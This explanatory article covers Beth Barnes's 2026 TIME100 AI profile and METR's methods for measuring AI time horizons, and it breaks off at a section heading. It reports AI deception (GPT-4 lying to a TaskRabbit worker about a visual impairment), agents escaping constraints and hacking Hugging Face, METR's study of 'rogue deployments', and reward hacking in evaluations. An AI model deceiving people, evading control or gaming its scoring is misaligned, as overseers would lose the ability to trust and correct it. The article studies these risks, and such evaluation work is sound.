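# Beth Barnes in the TIME100 AI 2026: METR's evaluation work and its influence

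## The TIME profile, Beth Barnes and METR

Beth Barnes is the founder and chief executive of METR (pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its staff test what the most advanced AI systems can do and study whether the companies that build them can keep them under control. On 27 August 2026, TIME put her on its TIME100 AI list, an annual selection of the 100 people its editors consider most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME reporter Harry Booth wrote the five-paragraph entry, *Beth Barnes* (2026). He had also profiled her for the 2024 list, in *Beth Barnes* (2024).

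The 2026 list was TIME's fourth. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), it is divided into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers, and the Leaders include Sam Altman and two colleagues from OpenAI, as well as Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Barnes therefore shares the list with people whose products her staff test. It also includes Arvind Raman, whom TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) lists as acting head of CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing.

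*How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) presents the edition as "the best new additions" to TIME's community of AI leaders, although Barnes already belonged to it. An article on the industry site The State of AI (2026) reports that Ayesha Javed, the lead editor, ran the selection over several months and worked partly from recommendations by industry figures and experts. It objects that editors who ask established people for names are partly measuring whom the field would like to see honoured. It also complains that "influential" covers too much. The list includes Liang Mong Song because his decisions at the chipmaker SMIC limit what China can manufacture, and Paris Hilton because a great many people hear what she says about AI.

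METR cannot block the release of a model and has no mass audience, so any influence Barnes has must come through people who make different decisions because of METR's measurements. Her place on the TIME100 AI list is weak evidence that this happens, though it does show that a reporter, some editors and probably some of their contacts think it does.

### What Booth claims

Booth begins the TIME profile with METR's best-known product, a chart that he says "has become a kind of Moore's Law". It tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. METR calls this the time horizon. Booth reports that it has doubled every four to seven months since 2023, and he extends the trend to month-long tasks by 2030. The summary of a 2025 interview with Barnes, *The most important graph in AI right now*, illustrates the doubling with figures that are now long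 out of date. At the time, models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, up from about 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that.

The comparison with Moore's law is fair up to a point. Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, eventually about every two years. His trend and METR's were both found in data, with no theory to guarantee that they would continue, and METR's covers far fewer years. Booth also describes the chart as tracking the "growing complexity" of tasks, which is slightly inaccurate. METR measures how long tasks take people, and a long task can be simple or a short one very difficult.

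In Booth's account, AI executives and investors cite the chart, as do people who fear that AI's rapid rise could imperil humanity. He makes no claim about governments, which is a little odd because METR lists a fair amount of government work. It belongs to an AI safety consortium under the US standards agency NIST and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Booth mentioned the British and American institutes in his 2024 profile for TIME. He may have been right to leave this work out in 2026, since working with an agency does not prove that METR ever changed the agency's views. Still, someone who read only the 2026 profile would think METR's audience was entirely private.

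Sceptics raise two objections to the chart. It covers only software-engineering tasks, and it requires an AI to succeed only half the time, when much real work needs far greater reliability. Both objections are reasonable. For example, anyone who needs a program to work 99 times in 100 learns little directly from the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sceptics can also cite a 2025 study, published by METR itself, in which AI coding assistants slowed experienced engineers down.

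Barnes told TIME that she is proudest of "being happy to publish evidence that points in very different directions". She also thinks the two findings clash less than they seem to, since AI in its current form can be overhyped even while many people underestimate the longer-term trend. Her view is coherent, because the study concerned early-2025 tools used by one kind of programmer, whereas the chart concerns the speed of change, and AI can be of limited use now and still be improving quickly. Whether that is the case here depends on details of both pieces of work that a five-paragraph profile has no room for. The study does support the claim that METR is independent, because METR published a result that it had little to gain from and that sceptics could use against its own chart.

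Booth writes that AI developers have given METR access to unreleased models even though METR has been willing to criticise them publicly. He doesn't name a company there, but he links to METR's review, dated 8 May 2026, of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A risk report is a company's published account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place, and METR reviewed the part on AI research and development. Because METR relies on companies for access, it has a reason to avoid criticising them. A published criticism is therefore some evidence of its independence, though one example doesn't show how often METR has withheld criticism.

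The longest paragraph in the TIME profile is about AI agents that act without permission. In March 2026, METR asked top AI companies for nonpublic information and placed a staff member inside Anthropic to find out whether an AI agent could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the models of the time might already be capable of small or temporary breakouts. Booth names only Anthropic, but Google, Meta and OpenAI also supplied models and information.

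Booth goes on to say that "two months later" an OpenAI model escaped its constraints and hacked another company, and that OpenAI is now working with METR to investigate. The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, and the break-in happened in July. The two months run from 19 May, when METR published its assessment, not from March, as his wording suggests. "An OpenAI model" is also too simple, because METR's investigation found that hundreds of agents took part. Booth's brief account makes METR seem to have predicted the break-in. The dangers are related, but METR's assessment was about what agents inside AI companies might be able to start, while the break-in began with agents that were taking a cybersecurity test.

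The profile ends with Barnes saying that many AI risks used to be theoretical because the models were not capable enough, but that they are now "getting increasingly close to being able to do some amount of damage". Her wording is surprisingly mild, given that the previous paragraph describes a model hacking a company.

Apart from governments, the biggest omission from the 2026 profile is Barnes's earlier work on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Booth reported in TIME in 2024 that Barnes had worked with Anthropic on the policy in the summer of 2023. In it, the company pledged to pause development beyond certain thresholds until it had the evaluations and safeguards to match. Other AI companies then adopted similar frameworks, and METR says it prototyped the approach. If influence means getting companies to do something they would not otherwise have done, this work is a better example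 than a chart that executives like to cite, although "worked with" doesn't specify how much Barnes contributed to the policy. In the 2026 profile, Booth also doesn't mention who funds METR or name anyone there except Barnes.

### From DeepMind to METR

Barnes previously worked at two of the companies whose models METR now tests. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, she worked with the chief scientist on scaling laws for forecasting progress in deep learning, according to her biography on METR's site, *Beth Barnes*. These laws relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. At OpenAI she helped to develop safety targets and evaluated techniques of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. She also tested code-writing models before release for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue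 something other than what their developers intend. Much of METR's later programme resembles this work, including its trend lines for AI progress and its tests of models before release.

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022. She told TIME in 2024 that a big factor was the chance to be an independent voice and to speak directly with policymakers and other labs "without having the lab's comms people having strong opinions".

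That year she started a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit of Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped pioneer the training of AI systems from human feedback. By the team's own count, 2023 was its first full year of operation. On 4 December 2023 it announced its new name, METR, which stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and its move out of ARC into "our own standalone nonprofit".

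Both of Booth's profiles say that Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. This simplification is harmless for most purposes, but it omits ARC's role and leads Booth to credit METR with a well-known GPT-4 experiment that the team ran while it was still part of ARC. METR's founding can be dated either to 2022, when the team was inside ARC, Christiano's nonprofit, or to December 2023, when it was independent. This ambiguity may also explain why the New York Times calls Barnes a co-founder, while METR calls her the founder.

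Barnes has not led METR continuously. In April 2024, METR announced that Emma Abele was moving from president to executive director and that Barnes was becoming head of research. Barnes was chief executive by the time of the 2025 interview and still held that title in the 2026 profile.

### What METR does

METR is a small organisation that listed 27 technical staff and 6 operations staff in November 2026, in addition to leadership and policy staff. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(3) charity, with no shareholders. Donations provide most of its funding. It takes no money from AI companies but does use free access to their models.

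METR's stated purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents "are on track to lose control of them". Its reasoning is roughly that AI systems will probably come to do most of what people can do, and that humanity could then lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. Hardly anyone wants that, but it could happen by accident, because decision-makers fail to see the danger, or because they see it and cannot agree on what to do. Events might also move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. METR therefore thinks the world needs early warnings based on evidence and a way to check what AI developers are doing to reduce the risk.

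METR notes in a footnote to this argument that earlier versions of the page included finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes among the things AI would one day do. METR removed the example because AI systems can do it now.

The argument depends on warnings that come before the harm and on people in power acting on them. METR can work on the warnings but cannot make anyone listen, so Barnes's influence matters to the whole effort.

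METR's early work concentrated on a few dramatic abilities, including autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and obtains more computing power. METR claims in a hiring notice that, thanks to its work, people now take it for granted that someone should test for this, and it points out that AI companies pledged to do so in their commitments to the White House. The companies did make that pledge, but the credit METR takes is its own assessment in a job advertisement. METR now measures a wider range of what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

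In his 2024 profile for TIME, Booth recounts the experiment with GPT-4, which in 2023 was a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at the time. The task was to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to check that a visitor is human. GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. When the worker grew suspicious and asked whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment and found such images hard to see.

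An evaluation is a structured test, like this one, of what a model can do or what it tends to do. Researchers had to give GPT-4 a hint about how to get around the CAPTCHA, so the test shows that the model could produce a serviceable lie after that hint, but not that it would have found the approach alone. Booth sees the result as both an early warning about deception and a sign that the models of the day could not get far by themselves. A single exchange with one worker also can't show how often a model would lie.

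A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and carries out the steps it writes. The model writes a step, such as sending a message to a worker, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result so that the model can write the next one. A model left to carry out a task over many steps in this way is an AI agent. A test of an agent is always partly a test of its scaffold, so a poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

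An agent can also look more capable than it is. If a program did the marking and checked only whether a file containing the word "passed" existed, an agent could create the file itself and get full marks without attempting the CAPTCHA. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The lie to the TaskRabbit worker was deceptive, but it wasn't reward hacking because it served the task the researchers had set. Evaluators have to look for reward hacking, for instance by reading the record of what the agent did, so that they don't credit the agent with a skill it hasn't shown.

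## How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon summarizes about a thousand test runs of one AI agent as a single length of time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. METR usually uses a probability of 50% but also publishes an 80% version. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

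The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, though people often mistake them for how long an AI can work unattended. When METR announced a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a Blockchain News headline described it as 14.5 hours of autonomous coding. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it can write code in one go and needs to look up less. It could also run for far longer than a person would need and still fail. METR doesn't report the agents' own times because they vary so much with the setup and with the company running the model.

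*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which Barnes co-wrote, introduced the method in March 2025 with a set of 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced that set with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and was used to calculate the figures for Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November. This update added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

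### The tasks

Each task is a self-contained piece of work on a computer, usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The agent gets written instructions, often with some code or data to start from, and a program marks the result. Kwa and colleagues give examples of very different lengths:

- A three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script: "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" or "run.md".
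- A 56-minute task asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions don't state the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files.
- An eight-hour task starts with a Python program for testing trading strategies on past data. The agent has to write custom code for a graphics chip, aiming to make the program 30 times faster without losing any of its functions.

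The shell-script question belongs to SWAA, short for "software atomic actions". METR wrote SWAA's 66 tasks, each of which takes a person about 30 seconds at most, to measure early models such as GPT-2 that could not do longer tasks. Most of the other tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), whose tasks take from one minute to about 30 hours. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in 2025 and 157 in TH1.1. The rest come from RE-Bench, a small group of machine-learning research problems. Human experts get eight hours for each problem. In one of them, the agent gets a language model with scrambled internal data and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

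For its long tasks, METR looks for work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

Automatic marking makes a thousand runs practical, but it rules out work whose quality only a person can judge. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that AI companies don't train their models on them, accidentally or deliberately.

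METR also revises its tasks. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It generally removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. Some models' horizons changed considerably with the update. GPT-5's 50% horizon, for example, rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task set.

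### Timing the humans

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays contractors to do it and calls each timed attempt a human baseline. The contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computer environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than other contractors. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours.

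METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, that means multiplying their times together and taking the square root, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. This reduces the effect of one very slow person on the result. The geometric mean also suits the data because human times tend to differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the success of AI models better than the ordinary average does.

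The decision to count only successful attempts is more debatable. Of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 272 failed. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of these failures had causes that don't apply to AI. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. Under the pay scheme, a contractor who was stuck could also expect to earn more by guessing or moving on to another task than by persisting.

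This is a fair reason for not treating every failure as a sign of difficulty, but leaving failures out can make tasks seem shorter than they are. If a task would take most people ten hours, but only those who solve it in four finish, METR records it as a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the models look less capable than they are, especially on long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

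Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, which was about an hour and a half, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because so many contractors gave up, and they are probably right. Still, a two-hour horizon for an AI doesn't mark the point at which it beats a person who has two hours.

The contractors are also new to each project they work on. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from one of METR's code repositories. One problem took a regular maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's tasks need less background knowledge, so the gap should usually be smaller, but the "human expert" in the definition is still a skilled person who is new to the work, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer.

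METR handles the two smaller groups of tasks differently. On RE-Bench everyone gets eight hours, so METR rates every task at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual setup would have added several seconds, too large an error for a task that takes two seconds.

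Some tasks have no successful baseline, so a METR researcher estimates the time from evidence such as how long staff took when they checked that the task worked, or how long similar tasks took. In the first version of the 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks had estimated times. The problem is much more serious for the longest tasks in TH1.1, which matter most for the strongest models. METR had human baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

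In March 2026, a METR researcher checked the accuracy of the task times by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing earlier estimates with the baselines METR later collected. About 80% of individual baselines fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily be a three-hour task.

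Errors of this size don't cancel out. The tasks listed as longest rank there partly because somebody overestimated their length, so they are probably shorter than METR thinks, and the best models' 50% horizons are probably too high. The researcher's rough correction lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but the researcher warns against taking those numbers too seriously. Ignoring failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction, and METR has too few long baselines to show which bias is larger.

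### Running the agents

Before the test, METR tries the model on a small, separate group of tasks called the development set. It uses these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. If METR did this on the test tasks, it could choose a scaffold that happened to suit them and made the model look better than it is.

The basic scaffold in the 2025 paper ran one command at a time until the model submitted an answer or reached a usage limit. Another scaffold, Triframe, has the model propose six possible commands at each step, three that follow a written plan and three that ignore it. The model then scores all six twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. METR also uses commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex.

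The software around the model affects the result, but usually not enough to change the overall conclusions. When METR moved from its own testing platform to Inspect, a system built by the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on both using the original tasks. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error. But METR found a statistically significant drop in average scores for o3 and GPT-4o, probably because the old scaffold suited them slightly better.

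METR then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, whereas Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and tasks need repairs.

METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For the others, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, and an agent that gets most of the way there receives no credit. This is a harsh way to score the hardest research problems, where partial progress might be quite informative about a model.

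METR next checks for reward hacking. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to flag suspicious runs, and several people then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. One RE-Bench task, which asks the agent to build a text-predicting model without using division or exponentiation, shows why this is hard to automate. Kwa and colleagues saw models use the forbidden operations indirectly, in ways that a program could not reliably catch, although they say this did not meaningfully affect their results. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, since an agent that runs out may fail a task it could have finished.

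### Fitting the curve

METR now has two numbers for each task: how long a person needs, and how often the agent passed. Success rates are generally high on short tasks and lower on long ones, but with plenty of exceptions. METR summarises them with a smooth S-shaped curve, known as a logistic curve. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

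Each agent has its own h and β. The 50% time horizon is h, because when a task takes a person exactly that long, t/h equals 1 and the formula gives 1/2 whatever β is.

β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It is easiest to understand through the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the task length doubles, the odds shrink by a factor of 2^β. With a β of 1 they halve. With a β of 0.5 they fall by only about 30%, so the curve is much flatter.

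METR finds the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that come in large families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an agent that can do one can often do the others. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

The approach comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods used in educational testing. These methods normally estimate a question's difficulty from how well people do on it. METR instead uses the time a task takes humans as its difficulty, which allows it to express an agent's ability in minutes or hours. This assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises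 between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any probability p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the part in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, which is 1/4.

For example, METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 put the 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes (870 minutes) and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes (63 minutes). The ratio 63/870 is about 0.072. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) equal to this ratio and taking logarithms gives 1/β ≈ 1.89, so β is about 0.53.

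Given h and β, the formula predicts the chance of success on a task of any length. The table compares Opus 4.6 with an imaginary agent that has the same 50% horizon but a β of 1.

| Time a person needs | Opus 4.6 (β ≈ 0.53) | Imaginary agent (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 98% |
| 1 hour 3 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 64% |
| 14 hours 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
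| 30 hours | 41% | 33% |
| 200 hours | 20% | 7% |

The two agents would have identical points on METR's main chart, but the imaginary one would be much more reliable on hour-long tasks. A β of 1 is plausible. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which implies a β of almost exactly 1. The bottom row of the table is pure extrapolation because TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours.

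The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 is about nine seconds, but that figure is unreliable and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring one properly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, nearly all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

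For the strongest models, better results on short tasks can lower the 50% time horizon calculated from the curve. A METR researcher recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few real failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. Removing the failures allowed a steeper curve. The 80% horizon rose, as one would expect, nearly doubling to over two hours.

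### The correction of March 2026

The starting point in that experiment was 12 hours rather than 14 and a half because METR had found a mistake in the meantime. Until 3 March 2026, its program scored each curve by how well it matched the results, minus a penalty equal to the square of β, so a curve with a lower β could be chosen over one that matched slightly better.

This kind of penalty, called regularisation, is a standard way to stop a model from fitting random quirks in a small dataset. Here it pulled β towards zero, which made all the curves a little too flat. Zero makes no sense as a default, because it would mean that an agent does equally well on tasks of every length.

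The effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks, so most of the evidence about it came from tasks shorter than its horizon. A flatter curve that still matched those high success rates crossed 50% at a longer task length, which made the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, most of the evidence came from tasks longer than their horizons, and the error tended to make the estimate too short. The 80% horizons were generally too short for models of every strength.

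The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the note imply that its 80% horizon rose to roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, which puts β at about 0.59. The worked example above is therefore correct for METR's February estimate, but not for its later one.

The regularisation mistake went unnoticed for a year. Kwa and colleagues had tried different strengths of regularisation in 2025 and found that this made little difference to the trend. That was reasonable at the time, when the best models were near the middle of the task set and there were plenty of results on both sides of their horizons. By February 2026 the best model was close to the edge, where fewer results constrain the curve, so its assumptions matter more. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which made the choice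 of curve a larger source of doubt than the mistake.

### What "50%" means across tasks

METR's formula uses only an agent's overall success rate at each task length. A 50% horizon of two hours could therefore describe an agent with an even chance on every two-hour task, or one that always succeeds on half of those tasks and always fails on the rest.

Real agents are somewhere in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose older horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest.

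For someone using such an agent, a second run is worth trying on a task from the third where its results vary, but would probably waste money on a task it always fails. A user who knows from experience which kinds of task the agent can handle will also get a success rate well above 50% by giving it those. The 50% is an average over METR's tasks, so a user may have good reason to expect a quite different success rate on a particular task.

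### Confidence intervals

Blockchain News reported that METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR calculates these intervals with the bootstrap, a method that uses the existing results to simulate results from a different selection of tasks.

TH1.1 has about 80 families of tasks. The program draws 80 or so at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear twice or more and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family, and the agent's attempts within each task, in the same way. It then fits the curve to this sample and records the horizon. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. For the original trend, Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times.

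The program has to work in three stages because the results are not independent. An agent that does well on one crossword will probably do well on the next, so treating the two results as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper end almost seven times the estimate. The model failed few long tasks, and when the random draw leaves some of them out, little remains to bring the curve down. Adding long tasks helps lower the upper end. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

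An unusually easy or hard selection of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's figure. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals became 14% wider. That estimate assumes the errors are random. If METR's contractors were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

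## What the time-horizon measurements have shown since 2025

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record at just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues plotted each record-setting model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line. They found that the record had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year.

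Time horizons grew faster in 2025. In August, just after the release of GPT-5, the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the horizon could reach eight hours by then, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 was only 2 hours 18 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was past eight hours by February 2026.

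### How much the doubling time depends on the tasks

METR's January 2026 revision of its task set made recent progress look even faster. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new set, TH1.1. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, making the trend line steeper.

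| Task set | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2025) | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original (2025) | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original (2025) | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% faster on the new tasks. More precisely, the doubling time was about 20% shorter, which means about 26% more doublings per year.

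The starting year affects the doubling time even more than the choice of tasks does. On TH1.1, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by a third. But the later start leaves few models to fit a line through, and METR gave no confidence interval for either of the figures since 2024. The figure since 2023, 131 days with an interval of 107 to 161, is a safer guide to the pace in early 2026. For the whole period since 2019, METR had to combine TH1.1 with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. A straight line fitted the combined data slightly less well than before, as would be expected if progress had sped up partway through.

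TIME's figure of "every four to seven months since 2023" combines two periods. The seven-month doubling time comes from the trend since 2019. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 4.3 months on one of METR's two task sets and 5.4 months on the other.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. There is no obviously correct way to choose tasks, so a doubling time always describes a particular group of models on a particular group of tasks. Within one task set, the doubling time is fairly stable. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, it changed by at most 10%.

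### How the task set ran out

TH1.1 was almost too easy when it came out in January, and METR warned in the announcement that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. After the correction in March, the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the corrected 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wide enough that Opus 4.6 could be no better than METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, or could have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person more than a week and a half of full-time work.

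Cotra, an AI forecaster who had recently joined METR, also looked at the results for individual tasks. The set had 19 software-engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. That is better evidence of a real advance than the 12-hour figure, since it doesn't depend on where a fitted curve crosses 50%.

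It also shows why the set could not measure much stronger models. Suppose all 19 tasks took a person 16 hours, and two agents had horizons of 50 and 100 hours. With curves about as steep as the one for Opus 4.6, METR's formula predicts that the first agent would pass between 12 and 13 tasks and the second about 14. The second agent can handle tasks twice as long, but its expected lead is less than two tasks, which a couple of lucky runs or one faulty marking program could hide. Adding many more tasks of the same length would reduce the effect of luck, but to tell the two agents apart easily, METR needs tasks that one of them usually fails.

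METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February called even the expanded set "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited staff time and tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

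By August, when TIME published its profile of Barnes, METR could no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the strongest models. In the profile, Booth compared the trend in time horizons with Moore's law but did not mention this limit.

### The November 2026 update

METR published the replacement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and ten colleagues, including Barnes, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI R&D acceleration, which is how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They measured the new time horizons on TH2, a set of longer tasks.

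The strongest models now have time horizons of about a working week. Faisal (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an example in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a report on the technology site Paktechstan, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet. If METR's figure is the 50% horizon, as usual, the headline overstates the result, because a model with that horizon fails at about half of the tasks that take a person a week.

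A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two TH1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This suggests that the fast pace of the previous two years continued, but it isn't evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. The original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling every seven months. Press coverage obscured the comparison by saying the chart had shown a doubling every four months, a figure that came from later models.

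The two task sets can provide a rough check on each other. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1. A 40-hour working week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings, and METR published the new result about a year later, which implies one doubling every four months or slightly less. The agreement is encouraging, although an hour on one task set may not be as hard as an hour on the other.

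The human times are a weak point because, according to Faisal, most of those in the new set are estimates. Paying experts to spend weeks on each of many tasks would be slow and very expensive, and some would give up, as many of METR's contractors did on much shorter work. But METR already had this problem with the longest tasks in TH1.1.

If METR's researchers overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, the measured horizon of a working week would really be two and a half days, but the doubling time would still be 3.6 months because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor. It would be more worrying if they overestimated long tasks by a larger factor than short ones. Because newer models complete longer tasks, their horizons would be inflated the most, and the 3.6-month figure would overstate the pace of progress.

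### Tasks that need judgment

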